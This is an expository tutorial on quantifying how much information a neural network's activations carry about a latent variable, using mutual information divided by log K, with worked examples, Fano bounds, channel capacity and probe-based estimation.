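# Measuring what a learned representation says about a latent variable: mutual information as a fraction of channel capacity

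## Representations, latent variables and mutual information

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from observing the other. The concept comes from the theory of telegraph and telephone lines. Neural network researchers use it to measure how strongly the numbers inside a network depend on some hidden fact about the data.

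For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, its activations. The representation R is the vector of activations at one layer and, if the network reads sequences, at one position in the sequence. An input often depends on a variable that does not appear in it directly, as a recording of speech depends on the speaker's native language. We call this a latent variable, Z, and assume it takes one of K values. We want to know how many bits about Z an observer can get from R.

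In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) make the question concrete with an experiment in which they control Z. They drew K Markov chains at random and kept them fixed. Each chain has ten states, and the next state depends only on the current one, according to a ten-by-ten table of transition probabilities. To make each training sequence, they picked one of the K chains, all equally likely, and ran it for up to 256 steps. They trained a small two-layer transformer to predict every next state. A transformer is a network in which each position can draw on earlier positions through an operation called attention. The input contained only the states, and the training objective included no label for the chain.

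The identity of the chain is useful all the same. One way to predict is to count, in the sequence so far, which states tend to follow which. A network that identifies the chain can instead use transition probabilities stored in its weights, and this gives good predictions from a shorter sequence. Gibson and colleagues found that some of their networks do this. In those networks the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a 64-dimensional vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. They call the average a task vector. In this case Z is the identity of the chain and R is the task vector. (Gibson and colleagues use the letter K both for the number of chains and for the identity of the chain.)

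Shannon (1948) described this kind of data source, which he called "mixed", in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. In a mixed source, one of several component processes is chosen at random at the start and then generates the whole sequence. Shannon's example has two processes, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

### Entropy, before and after looking

Before anyone looks at R, the uncertainty about Z is its entropy:

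$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\,\log p(z)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero only when one value is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K values are equally likely, so H(Z) is 6 bits for 64 equally likely chains. Shannon's lopsided mixture has an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even choice between two processes.

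Shannon showed that, up to the choice of unit, this is the only formula that satisfies three plausible requirements: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and when one choice is split into two successive ones, the original value is the weighted sum of the values for each. He put little weight on this theorem and wrote that the real justification for the definitions lay in their implications. One implication is that the best possible code for recording which chain produced each of a very long run of sequences needs H(Z) bits per sequence on average.

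An observation r changes the probabilities of the chains from p(z) to p(z|r), and these have an entropy of their own. The average of that entropy over all the values that R takes is the conditional entropy:

$$H(Z|R) = -\sum_{z,r} p(z,r)\,\log p(z|r)$$

For continuous activations, an integral replaces the sum over r. An observation never raises the uncertainty on average, but a single observation can. In the 0.2/0.8 mixture, for example, one observation can move the probabilities to fifty-fifty, which raises the uncertainty from 0.72 bits to 1 bit.

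Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z|R)$$

McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton (2018), in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, illustrate the subtraction with a die. A roll with six equally likely faces has log2 6 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether the result is odd or even leaves three possible faces, or log2 3 bits, so the parity provides log2 6 − log2 3 = 1 bit of information about the face.

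Putting the two definitions into the difference, and using p(z|r) = p(z,r)/p(r), gives a second form:

$$I(Z;R) = \sum_{z,r} p(z,r)\,\log \frac{p(z,r)}{p(z)\,p(r)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the joint distribution of Z and R with the one they would have if they were independent. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Z and R are independent. Mutual information is also symmetric in Z and R, so I(Z;R) equals H(R) − H(R|Z) as well. This second form is useful because it is sometimes easier to describe how the activations are distributed for each chain than to describe the probabilities of the chains for each activation vector. Gibson and colleagues use it to calculate their figure.

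### A two-by-two example

Take two equally likely processes. Process A emits 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and process B emits only 0. The input X is two symbols long. Suppose that R is a single activation that equals 1 when the second symbol is 1, and 0 otherwise. The joint probabilities are:

| | R = 0 | R = 1 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z = A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Z = B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
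| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

H(Z) is 1 bit. If R = 1, the process must be A, so no uncertainty remains. If R = 0, the probabilities are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so the entropy is 0.918 bits. R is 0 three quarters of the time, so H(Z|R) = 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and I(Z;R) = 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

The divergence form must give the same value. Its three nonzero terms are 1/4 × log2 2 for A with R = 1, 1/4 × log2(2/3) for A with R = 0, and 1/2 × log2(4/3) for B with R = 0. These are about 0.250, −0.146 and 0.208, and they sum to 0.311 when added before rounding.

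An observer who guesses A when R = 1 and B when R = 0 is right 75% of the time, although R provides only 0.311 bits out of 1. The accuracy seems high because a blind guess is already right half the time. Shannon gives a clearer example of the gap between accuracy and information. If a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred at random, it transmits 919 bits of information a second, not the 990 found by subtracting the errors. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per digit. If the line flipped half its digits at random, it would transmit no information.

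### Where the randomness comes from

Mutual information is defined between two random variables, but a trained network's weights are fixed. Unless the network has a deliberately random component, the same sequence always produces the same activations, so R is a function of the input, R = f(X).

All the randomness comes from sampling a chain and then sampling an input sequence from that chain. Two sequences from the same chain contain somewhat different numbers of each transition, so their task vectors also differ. Gibson and colleagues approximate the task vectors of each chain as a cloud around a centre specific to that chain, with covariance inversely proportional to the sequence length. Where the clouds of two chains overlap, the task vector does not fully determine which chain produced the sequence. H(Z|R) is the average uncertainty about the chain that remains once the task vector is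 known.

I(Z;R) depends on the input distribution, layer and position as well as the weights, so a figure quoted without these details is incomplete. Gibson and colleagues calculate theirs for sequences of length 128, half the maximum, and a different length would give a different number for the same network. Because mutual information is defined over a distribution, it can't be calculated for a single activation vector.

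### Processing cannot add information

The three variables stand in a line, Z → X → R. The chain affects the sequence, the sequence determines the activations, and the chain has no other route to the activations. For any variables in this arrangement the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(Z;R) \;\le\; I(Z;X) \;\le\; H(Z)$$

The information that X and R together carry about Z can be counted in two ways. Starting with X, the total is I(Z;X), since R adds nothing once X is known. Starting with R, the total is I(Z;R) plus whatever X adds, which cannot be negative. So I(Z;X) is at least as large as I(Z;R). The second inequality holds because H(Z|X) cannot be negative. Shannon already had a version of this result for a message that undergoes arbitrary operations before and after transmission.

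In the two-process example, the only ambiguous input is 00. It occurs with probability 5/8 and leaves probabilities of 1/5 for A and 4/5 for B, so I(Z;X) is 0.549 bits. The activation that copies the second symbol captures 0.311 bits. An activation that equals 1 when either symbol is 1 captures all 0.549 bits, even though it merges three different inputs into one value, so a representation can discard much of the input without losing any information about Z. No representation can reach 1 bit from two symbols, because the missing 0.451 bits are not in the data. With eight symbols, I(Z;X) rises to 0.98 bits. A low I(Z;R) may therefore be due to a short or ambiguous input rather than a flaw in the network.

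In a transformer, the inequality fails if Z enters the network by a route other than the input sequence. In one experiment, Gibson and colleagues fed the true identity of the chain into the last processing block to speed up memorization, so activations downstream of that point could carry more information about Z than the sequence does. The inequality also applies only to whole layers, with all their positions, so information at a single position can increase from one layer to the next. In the networks that build task vectors, the first layer's activations at the last position depend on little more than the last two states. The second layer's attention then brings in pairs of states from the entire sequence. Information about the chain at that position can therefore rise steeply from the first layer to the second, and the inequality still holds because the pairs were already present at other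 positions.

### Why not correlation

A correlation coefficient is a poor fit here, although it would be easier to compute. The chains' names are arbitrary, and renumbering them would change the correlation between Z and an activation without changing the network. Correlation also detects only linear dependence. Suppose an activation is 0 whenever Z = 0, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability whenever Z = 1. The correlation is exactly zero, yet the activation identifies Z without error, and if both values of Z are equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit. According to *Estimating Mutual Information*, the advantage of mutual information over linear correlation is that it detects dependence that does not appear in the covariance, and is zero only if the variables are strictly independent.

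The other reason is that I(Z;R) is invariant under any smooth, invertible transformation of R. *Mutual information for fitting deep nonlinear models* (2016) shows this with a series of transformed variables. The invertible transformations leave the mutual information unchanged while the correlation goes from positive through zero to negative. Only a cosine, which is not invertible, lowers the mutual information. According to *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017), distance covariance and kernel-based measures of dependence do not have this invariance in general either.

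A change of coordinates can change the entropy of a continuous variable, but it leaves mutual information unchanged. Shannon explained that the change multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio inside the logarithm by the same factor. For example, doubling every activation in a 64-dimensional vector R adds 64 bits to both H(R) and H(R|Z), so their difference, the mutual information I(R;Z), stays the same.

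Invariance under invertible maps is useful for comparing networks, since the scale and orientation of activations are largely accidents of training. But if one layer sorts the chains into well-separated clusters and another tangles them so that no simple readout could separate them, I(Z;R) is still identical when an invertible map connects the two layers. Exact mutual information may therefore fail to detect a representation becoming organized during training.

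### The representation as the output of a channel

In Shannon's mathematics, a channel is a table that gives the probability of each possible output symbol for each input symbol. The table leaves out the physical medium, such as a wire or a radio band, that the word "channel" usually refers to. Shannon distinguished two ways a signal can change in transmission. Distortion is a fixed function of the input, which a receiver can undo if the function has an inverse. Noise changes the signal at random, so no receiver can reliably undo it.

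The channel from Z to R fits this description. The input symbol is the identity of the chain and the output is the activation vector, with p(r|z) equal to the total probability, under chain z, of all the sequences that the network maps to r. The noise is the randomness in which sequence the chain generates. The network comes after the noise and acts as distortion, a fixed function that may merge sequences worth distinguishing.

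The analogy is limited because Shannon's central theorems assume a sender who can choose a code and spread a message over many uses of the channel to make errors as rare as desired. Here nobody chooses a code and each sequence is a single use, so the theorems about reliable transmission do not apply to a single activation vector. McDonnell and colleagues warn that entropy and mutual information were named for their role in particular engineering problems, and that it is a mistake to assume they mean anything outside those problems without further justification. The definition of I(Z;R) still applies, since it needs only p(z) and p(r|z). The capacity of a channel with K possible inputs also still cannot exceed log K, which is the value Gibson and colleagues divide by.

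## What dividing by log K means

Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can give:

$$C = \max_{p(z)} I(Z;R) = \max_{p(z)}\,[\,H(Z) - H(Z|R)\,]$$

In a noiseless channel, every output comes from exactly one input. H(Z|R) is then zero for any input frequencies, so the mutual information equals H(Z). The capacity is therefore the largest possible entropy of K inputs, which is log K when they are equally likely. Noise makes H(Z|R) positive, which lowers the mutual information below H(Z), so no channel with K inputs has a capacity above log K.

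Dividing by log K puts the mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$f = \frac{I(Z;R)}{\log K}$$

The unit cancels, so the fraction is the same in bits and in nats. Log K grows slowly with K, the number of classes (the values of Z). It is 1 bit for two classes, 3.17 bits for nine concepts that researchers injected into a language model, 6 bits for 64 Markov chains and 12 bits for 4,096.

### Reading the scale

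A fraction of 0 means that Z and R are independent, so seeing R tells an observer nothing about the class. A fraction of 1 means that the classes are equally likely and R always identifies the right one. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and treated each network as a channel from the digit's label to the network's answer. With ten digits, the information can be at most log2 10, or about 3.32 bits. Before training, the answers have little to do with the digits, so the information is low. Once a network gets every digit right, "information equals capacity".

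Very different representations can have the same fraction between 0 and 1, because the fraction is an average. With 64 equally likely chains, a fraction of one half is 3 bits. R provides 3 bits if it reveals only which of 8 groups of 8 chains contains the correct one. It also provides 3 bits if it identifies the chain with certainty for half of the sequences and gives no clue for the other half, because the remaining uncertainty is then 0 bits half the time and 6 bits half the time, which averages 3. An observer using R would guess the chain correctly 12.5% of the time in the first case and 51% of the time in the second.

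One way to make it more tangible is to convert the remaining uncertainty into a number of candidates. An observer with H(Z|R) bits of uncertainty is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 2^H(Z|R) equally likely options. This number is the perplexity, which *Enhancing Confusion Entropy (CEN) for binary and multiclass classification* describes as the effective number of classes a classifier sees. For equally likely classes it works out to

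$$2^{H(Z|R)} = K^{\,1-f}$$

With 64 chains, a fraction of 0.5 leaves 8 effective candidates and a fraction of 0.9 leaves about 1.5. The scale is logarithmic, so each increase of one sixth in the fraction halves the number of effective candidates, whether from 64 to 32 or from 2 to 1.

### Why accuracy does not determine the fraction

Suppose a readout identifies the correct class half the time among eight equally likely classes, and its errors are spread evenly over the other seven. The uncertainty that remains once the output is known has two parts. Whether the output is correct is uncertain by 1 bit. When it is wrong, which happens half the time, the true class is one of the other seven, and this adds ½ × log2 7 = 1.40 bits. The readout therefore provides 3 − 2.40 = 0.60 bits, or 20% of log K.

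Now suppose the classes form four pairs, and the readout always picks the right pair but chooses between its two classes at random. This readout is also right half the time. Only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, about which class in the pair is the true one, so the readout provides 2 of the 3 bits, or 67%. The table includes other readouts of the same eight classes.

| Errors of the readout | Accuracy | Information | Fraction of log K |
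| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly over seven classes | 50% | 0.60 bits | 20% |
| Spread evenly over seven classes | 60% | 0.91 bits | 30% |
| Spread evenly over seven classes | 86% | 2.0 bits | 67% |
| All on one partner class | 50% | 2 bits | 67% |
| Every label swapped by a fixed one-to-one rule | 0% | 3 bits | 100% |

A readout with evenly spread errors needs 86% accuracy to carry as much information as the pairwise readout does at 50%. In *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014) call it a paradox of accuracy when a less accurate model has greater predictive power than a more accurate one. They support the point by examining every possible confusion matrix for classifiers with two, three and four classes.

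The last row of the table illustrates an objection to relying on information alone. A medical classifier that always swapped "healthy" and "ill" would have perfect mutual information but give every patient the wrong diagnosis. *Enhancing Confusion Entropy* finds, on similar grounds, that information-based scores are useful but each is too narrow to grade a classifier by itself. The objection is weaker for a representation, because activations have no labels attached. If they separate the classes, anyone who reads them can assign the right labels.

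### Fano's inequality

Accuracy does not fix the fraction, but the fraction limits the accuracy. The limit comes from Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain with the same two-part count as above. Let P be the probability that a guess about Z is wrong. Someone who hears the guess and wants to know the true class can first ask whether the guess is right. The answer resolves h(P) bits, where h(P) = −P log2 P − (1−P) log2 (1−P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. If the guess is wrong, at most K − 1 candidates remain. The uncertainty that remains after the guess therefore cannot exceed

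$$h(P) + P\,\log_2(K-1)$$

Any guess based on R contains at most as much information about Z as R does, by the data processing inequality. So H(Z|R) cannot exceed this expression either, whatever the method of guessing. For equally likely classes, rounding h(P) up to 1 and K − 1 up to K gives a simpler and slightly weaker version that contains the fraction directly:

$$P \;\ge\; 1 - f - \frac{1}{\log_2 K}$$

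With 64 chains and a fraction of one half, the simple version gives an error rate of at least 33%. The exact version gives at least 35%, so no probe can identify the right chain more than about 65% of the time. With two classes the simple version is useless, because 1/log2 K is 1. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the exact version for this case, and it gives an error rate of at least 11% for a fraction of one half. In the earlier example with two processes and an activation carrying 0.311 bits, the bound is 18%, and the best guess is wrong 25% of the time.

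*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) also lists two upper bounds on the error rate of the best possible guess: half of H(Z|R) in bits, and 1 − 2^(−H(Z|R)). For 64 chains at a fraction of one half, H(Z|R) is 3 bits, so the first bound is a meaningless 150% and the second is 87.5%. The best error rate therefore lies between 35% and 87.5%. It is at the top of this range if the observer knows only which group of 8 the chain belongs to, and at the bottom if errors are spread evenly over the wrong chains. At a fraction of 0.95 the range narrows to between about 2% and 15%, so a high fraction constrains accuracy much more tightly than a middling one.

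The inequality also gives a minimum fraction for a known accuracy. Hintze and Adami trained their ordinary network to 96% accuracy. For ten equally likely digits, an error rate of 4% leaves at most 0.24 + 0.04 × log2 9 = 0.37 bits of uncertainty, so the fraction is at least 89%.

### Three denominators

All of these readings assume equally likely classes. When the classes have unequal frequencies, H(Z) is smaller than log K, so even a perfect representation cannot reach a fraction of 1. For example, if two classes have frequencies of 95% and 5%, H(Z) is 0.286 bits and log K is 1 bit, so the fraction is at most 0.29.

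Statisticians often divide by H(Z) instead of log K. The ratio I(Z;R)/H(Z), called the uncertainty coefficient or Theil's U, is the share of the uncertainty about Z that observing R removes. It is always 100% when R determines Z. When the classes are equally likely, the uncertainty coefficient equals the fraction of log K, so Gibson and colleagues, whose chains were all equally likely, did not have to choose between them.

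The third candidate is the true capacity C of the channel from Z to R, which accounts for the channel's noise. Suppose there are three equally likely classes, and R separates the first from the other two but does not distinguish between those two. R then has two distinguishable outcomes, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so I(Z;R) is 0.918 bits. Log K is 1.585 bits, but the true capacity is 1 bit because the channel is equivalent to a noiseless channel with two inputs. It reaches this capacity when the first class occurs half the time. Shannon worked out this channel as an example and noted that the other half of the probability can be divided between the two merged classes in any way.

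The three denominators can give very different impressions of the same representation:

| Case | I(Z;R) | Divided by log K | Divided by H(Z) | Divided by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes, 95% and 5%, always identified | 0.286 bits | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| Two classes, 95% and 5%, each mistaken for the other 10% of the time | 0.115 bits | 12% | 40% | 22% |
| Three equal classes, two of them merged | 0.918 bits | 58% | 58% | 92% |
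| 64 equal classes, R shows only which half | 1 bit | 17% | 17% | 100% |

The second row also shows that the uncertainty coefficient does not fully correct for unequal class frequencies. If the two classes were equally likely, the same 10% error rate in each direction would give 0.531 bits and an uncertainty coefficient of 53%, not 40%. Class frequencies affect both the numerator and the denominator, so two datasets with different frequencies can give different coefficients for an identical channel. Where possible, it is cleaner to evaluate the network on equal numbers of examples from each class, but the result then applies to balanced data, which may not match the network's normal use.

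The last row is the best argument against dividing by true capacity. A representation that shows only which half of 64 classes contains the answer loses five sixths of the information, yet it scores 100% because it is compared with its own capacity of 1 bit. Both 50%-accurate readouts of eight classes also score 100%, with capacities of 0.60 and 2 bits. Shannon showed that equally likely inputs achieve capacity when, as in both readouts, every input has the same set of output probabilities and every output has the same set of probabilities across inputs. Dividing by C measures how well the class frequencies suit the channel. Someone studying a representation usually wants to know how good the channel is, so log K is a more suitable divisor because it does not depend on the channel.

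A denominator that depends on the readout also causes trouble when researchers compare a clustering of data with known labels. They often divide the mutual information by an average of the two entropies. Suppose a clustering splits each of eight equal classes into two equal halves. It identifies the class perfectly, with 3 bits of information, but its own entropy is 4 bits, so dividing by the average of 3 and 4 gives only 86%. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) argues that symmetric normalization of this kind makes the score depend spuriously on the labelling, and recommends an asymmetric version. It also corrects for the information in the contingency table, which records how often each label occurs with each cluster. In its tests on algorithms that find communities in networks, which algorithm scores best depends substantially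 on the measure.

### Computing the true capacity

In the merged-class example it is easy to see which input frequencies achieve capacity. For most channels there is no simple formula, and the standard numerical method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts from any input distribution that gives every class some probability, usually the uniform one, and repeats these steps:

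1. Compute the overall output distribution p(r) under the current input probabilities.
2. For each class z, compute D(z), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that class's own output distribution p(r|z) from p(r).
3. Multiply the probability of each class by 2^D(z), with D(z) in bits, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

*Geometrical interpretation and improvements of the Blahut-Arimoto's algorithm* (2010) writes the update in this form. Mutual information is the average of D(z) over the classes, so the algorithm increases it by shifting probability from classes whose outputs are close to the average output to classes whose outputs are further from it.

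In the merged example, with a uniform start, the two outcomes of R have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The class that R can identify has D = log2 3 = 1.585 bits, and each merged class has D = log2 1.5 = 0.585 bits. Multiplying the three probabilities of 1/3 by 3, 1.5 and 1.5 gives 1, ½ and ½, which rescale to ½, ¼ and ¼. The two outcomes of R are now equally likely and every D(z) equals 1 bit. Further updates change nothing, so the algorithm has found the capacity of 1 bit in one step.

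Other channels take more steps. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, state that the mutual information rises steadily towards capacity, and that the number of steps needed to get within *a* bits of capacity grows at most in proportion to 1/*a*. A user can stop once no class's probability has grown by a factor of more than 2^*a* in the latest step. A bound in Scarlett and Cevher's guide also implies that capacity cannot exceed the largest D(z), so at every step it lies between the average and the maximum of the D(z). At the uniform start of the merged example, these limits are 0.918 and 1.585 bits.

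The difficulty is the size of the table p(r|z). Pinto and Ribeiro study a channel that deletes bits at random from a string, and even with an efficient implementation on graphics processors they stop at 31-bit strings, or about two billion possible inputs. A neural network usually has few classes, but R is a vector of real numbers, and nobody has a table of p(r|z) for 64-dimensional activations. A researcher could run the algorithm on a probe's confusion matrix, but this would give the capacity from Z to the probe's answers, which may be much lower than the capacity from Z to R.

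For these reasons, "fraction of capacity" in work on representations usually means mutual information divided by log K. Gibson and colleagues write "channel capacity log2 K", and Hintze and Adami's remark about information equalling capacity also concerns an error-free channel. Log K is the capacity of an error-free channel with K inputs, and the network's own channel may have less.

### The ceiling set by the input

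Because of the data processing inequality, the input also sets a ceiling on the fraction:

$$f \;\le\; \frac{I(Z;X)}{\log K}$$

This ceiling can be very low. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it once. One coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The toss leaves h(0.3) = 0.881 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was, so a network given the result can capture at most 0.119 bits, or about 12% of log K, however it is trained. A network that scores 11% of log K has captured 93% of the available information, even though its score suggests it has learned almost nothing.

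More data raises the ceiling, though with diminishing returns. Two tosses provide 0.219 bits and ten provide 0.68. Scarlett and Cevher show that observations that are independent once Z is fixed together carry at most the sum of the information each carries alone. By this rule, reaching 90% of log K takes at least eight tosses. It actually takes more than ten, since ten reach only 68%. The rule underestimates the number because later tosses partly repeat the information in earlier ones.

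It is therefore useful to report I(Z;R)/I(Z;X), the share of the available information that the representation keeps, alongside the fraction of log K. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) explains that under the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, a representation should keep all the information the input contains about the target, so that I(Z;R) equals I(Z;X). Geiger gives an example with four equally likely classes, assuming that the input fully determines the class. I(Z;X) and log K are then both 2 bits, so the two fractions are equal.

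Computing I(Z;X) requires the probability of each class given the input. Gibson and colleagues generated their own data and know every transition table, so they can calculate these probabilities with Bayes' rule. One of the ideal predictors they compare their networks with does this, using the counts of neighbouring pairs of states to infer which of the K chains probably produced the sequence. Another uses only the counts of single states. Its ceiling is lower because two chains can have the same state frequencies but visit the states in different orders. For text or photographs, nobody knows the true probabilities. If people can label the inputs reliably, the ceiling must be close to H(Z), but for a vague property such as an author's mood, it could be almost anywhere between zero and H(Z).

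The representation can also limit the mutual information. Three units that are each either on or off have only eight joint states, so they carry at most 3 bits, half of the 6 bits needed to identify one of 64 equally likely classes. Scarlett and Cevher use Fano's inequality to show that identifying one of K equally likely classes with an error rate of at most δ takes at least (1−δ) log2 K − 1 binary values. For 64 classes and a 10% error rate, that is at least five. Hintze and Adami similarly note that a hidden layer needs at least as much entropy as the labels to transmit them perfectly. Their 20 hidden units, each reduced to two states, could have up to 20 bits of entropy, far more than the 3.32 they needed. Real-valued activations have no such limit in principle.

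### Comparing fractions across different K

Fractions computed with the same K, class frequencies and inputs can be compared directly, because the denominator is constant. Ranking layers, networks or checkpoints by fraction gives the same order as ranking them by bits. Normalization does not, however, remove estimation error.

Only fractions of 0 and 1 mean the same thing for every K. A fraction of one half is 1 bit with four classes, which leaves 2 effective candidates, 3 bits with 64 classes, which leaves 8, and 6 bits with 4,096 classes, which leaves 64. Similarly, 3 bits is 100% of the maximum for eight classes but only 25% for 4,096. The fraction can therefore fall as a researcher adds classes even if the representation carries as much information as before, or more.

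Accuracy does not avoid this problem. A readout that is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly scores 0% with two classes, 20% with eight, 34% with 64 and 40% with 1,024. The rise is reasonable, because being right half the time is harder with 1,024 options than with two. But it means that readouts with equal accuracy can have different fractions, and that the fraction can rise without any gain in accuracy.

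The ceiling, I(Z;X), usually changes with K too. Gibson and colleagues drew all their chains from the same distribution of transition tables. With more chains, it is more likely that some are similar and therefore harder to tell apart from a sequence of fixed length. The fraction can therefore fall at large K even if the network uses its input perfectly. A fair comparison between 64 chains and 4,096 would need I(Z;X) for both.

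We also choose how finely to divide Z. If R determines which of 8 groups of 8 chains contains the answer, the fraction is 50% with the 64 chains as classes and 100% with the 8 groups as classes. Scarlett and Cevher treat this in a version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers. If any member of the right group counts as correct, the effective number of classes is K divided by the group size, and the denominator is the log of that number.

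*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) examines six mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, and splits their activations into two components. For each component, it reports normalized mutual information with the language of the text, the identity of the token (a word or part of a word) and the token's position in the sequence. The stated purpose of normalizing is to allow comparison across features with different numbers of values. The main finding is that one component carries more information than the other about all three features. Normalization cannot affect this result, because both components' scores for a given feature are divided by the same number. Concluding from the percentages that a model represents language better than token identity would be riskier, because the two features differ in number of values, class frequencies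 and input ceiling. The token identity test covers the 100 most common tokens, whose frequencies in ordinary text are far from equal.

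## Estimating the information with a trained classifier

Even without the table p(r|z), researchers can often collect thousands of activation vectors with known values of Z. They can use these to train a probe, a classifier that takes R as input and outputs a probability q(z|r) for each of the K values of Z. The quality of those probabilities gives a lower bound on how much information the activations contain about Z.

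### The procedure

1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe cannot change the activations.
2. Run inputs with known Z through the network and record R at one layer and position. This gives a set of pairs (R, Z).
3. Split the pairs into training, validation and test sets. Pairs from the same input sequence should go into the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of the training data.
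4. Train the probe to predict Z on the training set, and use the validation set to choose its size and decide when to stop.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the test set. This is the average of −log2 q(z|r), where z is the true value.
6. Subtract the cross-entropy from H(Z) and divide by log2 K.

With 64 equally likely Markov chains and a test cross-entropy of 1.5 bits, the estimate is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 bits, or 75% of log K. Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, which need converting to bits first.

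Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this procedure to BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, with Z as the word's part of speech. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy. The English data had 16 parts of speech with an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe had a test cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The estimate is therefore 3.38 bits, which is 84.5% of log K and 94% of H(Z).

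### Why the result is a lower bound

Let p(z|r) be the true probabilities of the classes given the activations. Since log q equals log p minus log(p/q), the expected cross-entropy of the probe splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log q(Z|R) = H(Z|R) + \mathbb{E}_R\, D\big(p(\cdot|R)\,\|\,q(\cdot|R)\big)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the probe's. Subtracting both sides from H(Z) gives

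$$H(Z) + \mathbb{E}\,\log q(Z|R) = I(Z;R) - \mathbb{E}_R\, D\big(p(\cdot|R)\,\|\,q(\cdot|R)\big)$$

The procedure estimates the left side. The divergence is never negative, so the expected estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information, and it equals it only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right.

*The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov) uses this bound to design encoders that send as much information as possible through a noisy channel, with q as the decoder. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) uses it in place of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which has to enumerate every state. The bound needs only samples and a decoder trained on them.

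The guarantee holds only in expectation, so a small test set can still give an estimate above the true information by chance, which is one reason to report confidence intervals. It also requires data that the probe has not trained on. A large probe can memorize its training labels, which brings the training cross-entropy close to zero and the estimate close to H(Z) even if R and Z are independent.

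The estimate can be negative. A probe that ignores R and always outputs the class frequencies has a cross-entropy of H(Z) and an estimate of exactly 0, so a negative estimate means that the probe predicts Z worse than the class frequencies alone. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, give an example with two independent variables and an observer who wrongly believes that they tend to match. With two classes, the observer gives probability 2/3 to a match when the correct value is 1/2. The cross-entropy is then 1.085 bits and the estimate is −0.085 bits, although the true information is 0. Barber and Agakov also got negative bounds from a few poor decoders, and left those decoders out of one of their plots.

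### An example with two Gaussians

Suppose that Z has two equally likely values and R is a single activation. R is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean −1 in the first class and +1 in the second. The true log-odds for the second class are 2r, so a linear probe can represent them exactly. With enough training data, it would recover all of the mutual information, about 0.49 bits.

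An observer who only guesses the more likely class picks the second class whenever r is positive, and is right 84% of the time. The guess is a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 16%. It carries 1 − h(0.16) = 0.37 bits, so about a quarter of the information in r is lost. This happens because the guess is the same for r = 0.1 and r = 2, although the second class has a probability of 55% in the first case and 98% in the second. A confusion matrix has the same limitation because it records only the guesses.

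The opposite error is to keep the probabilities but exaggerate them. If training leaves the probe's weight too large, the log-odds are too extreme, but the guesses and the accuracy do not change:

| Readout | Accuracy | Estimated information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct log-odds, 2r | 84% | 0.49 bits |
| Guesses only | 84% | 0.37 bits |
| Log-odds twice too large, 4r | 84% | 0.38 bits |
| Log-odds five times too large, 10r | 84% | −0.26 bits |

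A probe is calibrated if, among the cases where it gives a class a probability of 90%, that class is correct 90% of the time. The last two probes are overconfident. Confident mistakes produce a large logarithmic loss. Giving the true class a probability of 0.001 results in a loss of about 10 bits, equal to the uncertainty among 1,024 equally likely options.

Large probes that train for too long are often overconfident, which can hide information that the representation contains. Researchers can easily correct this by stopping training when validation cross-entropy stops improving, even if accuracy is still rising, or by rescaling the log-odds by a constant fitted to the validation set. In this example, dividing the last probe's log-odds by five raises the estimate from −0.26 bits to 0.49 bits.

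*Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) shows how loosely accuracy constrains such estimates. With K classes, a probe gives the true class a probability of at least 1/K when its guess is right and at most 1/2 when its guess is wrong. For two equally likely classes and 84% accuracy, these bounds only show that the estimate is at most 0.84 bits. The lower limit depends on the smallest probability that the probe gives to the true class. If that is 0.001, the lower limit is −1.4 bits.

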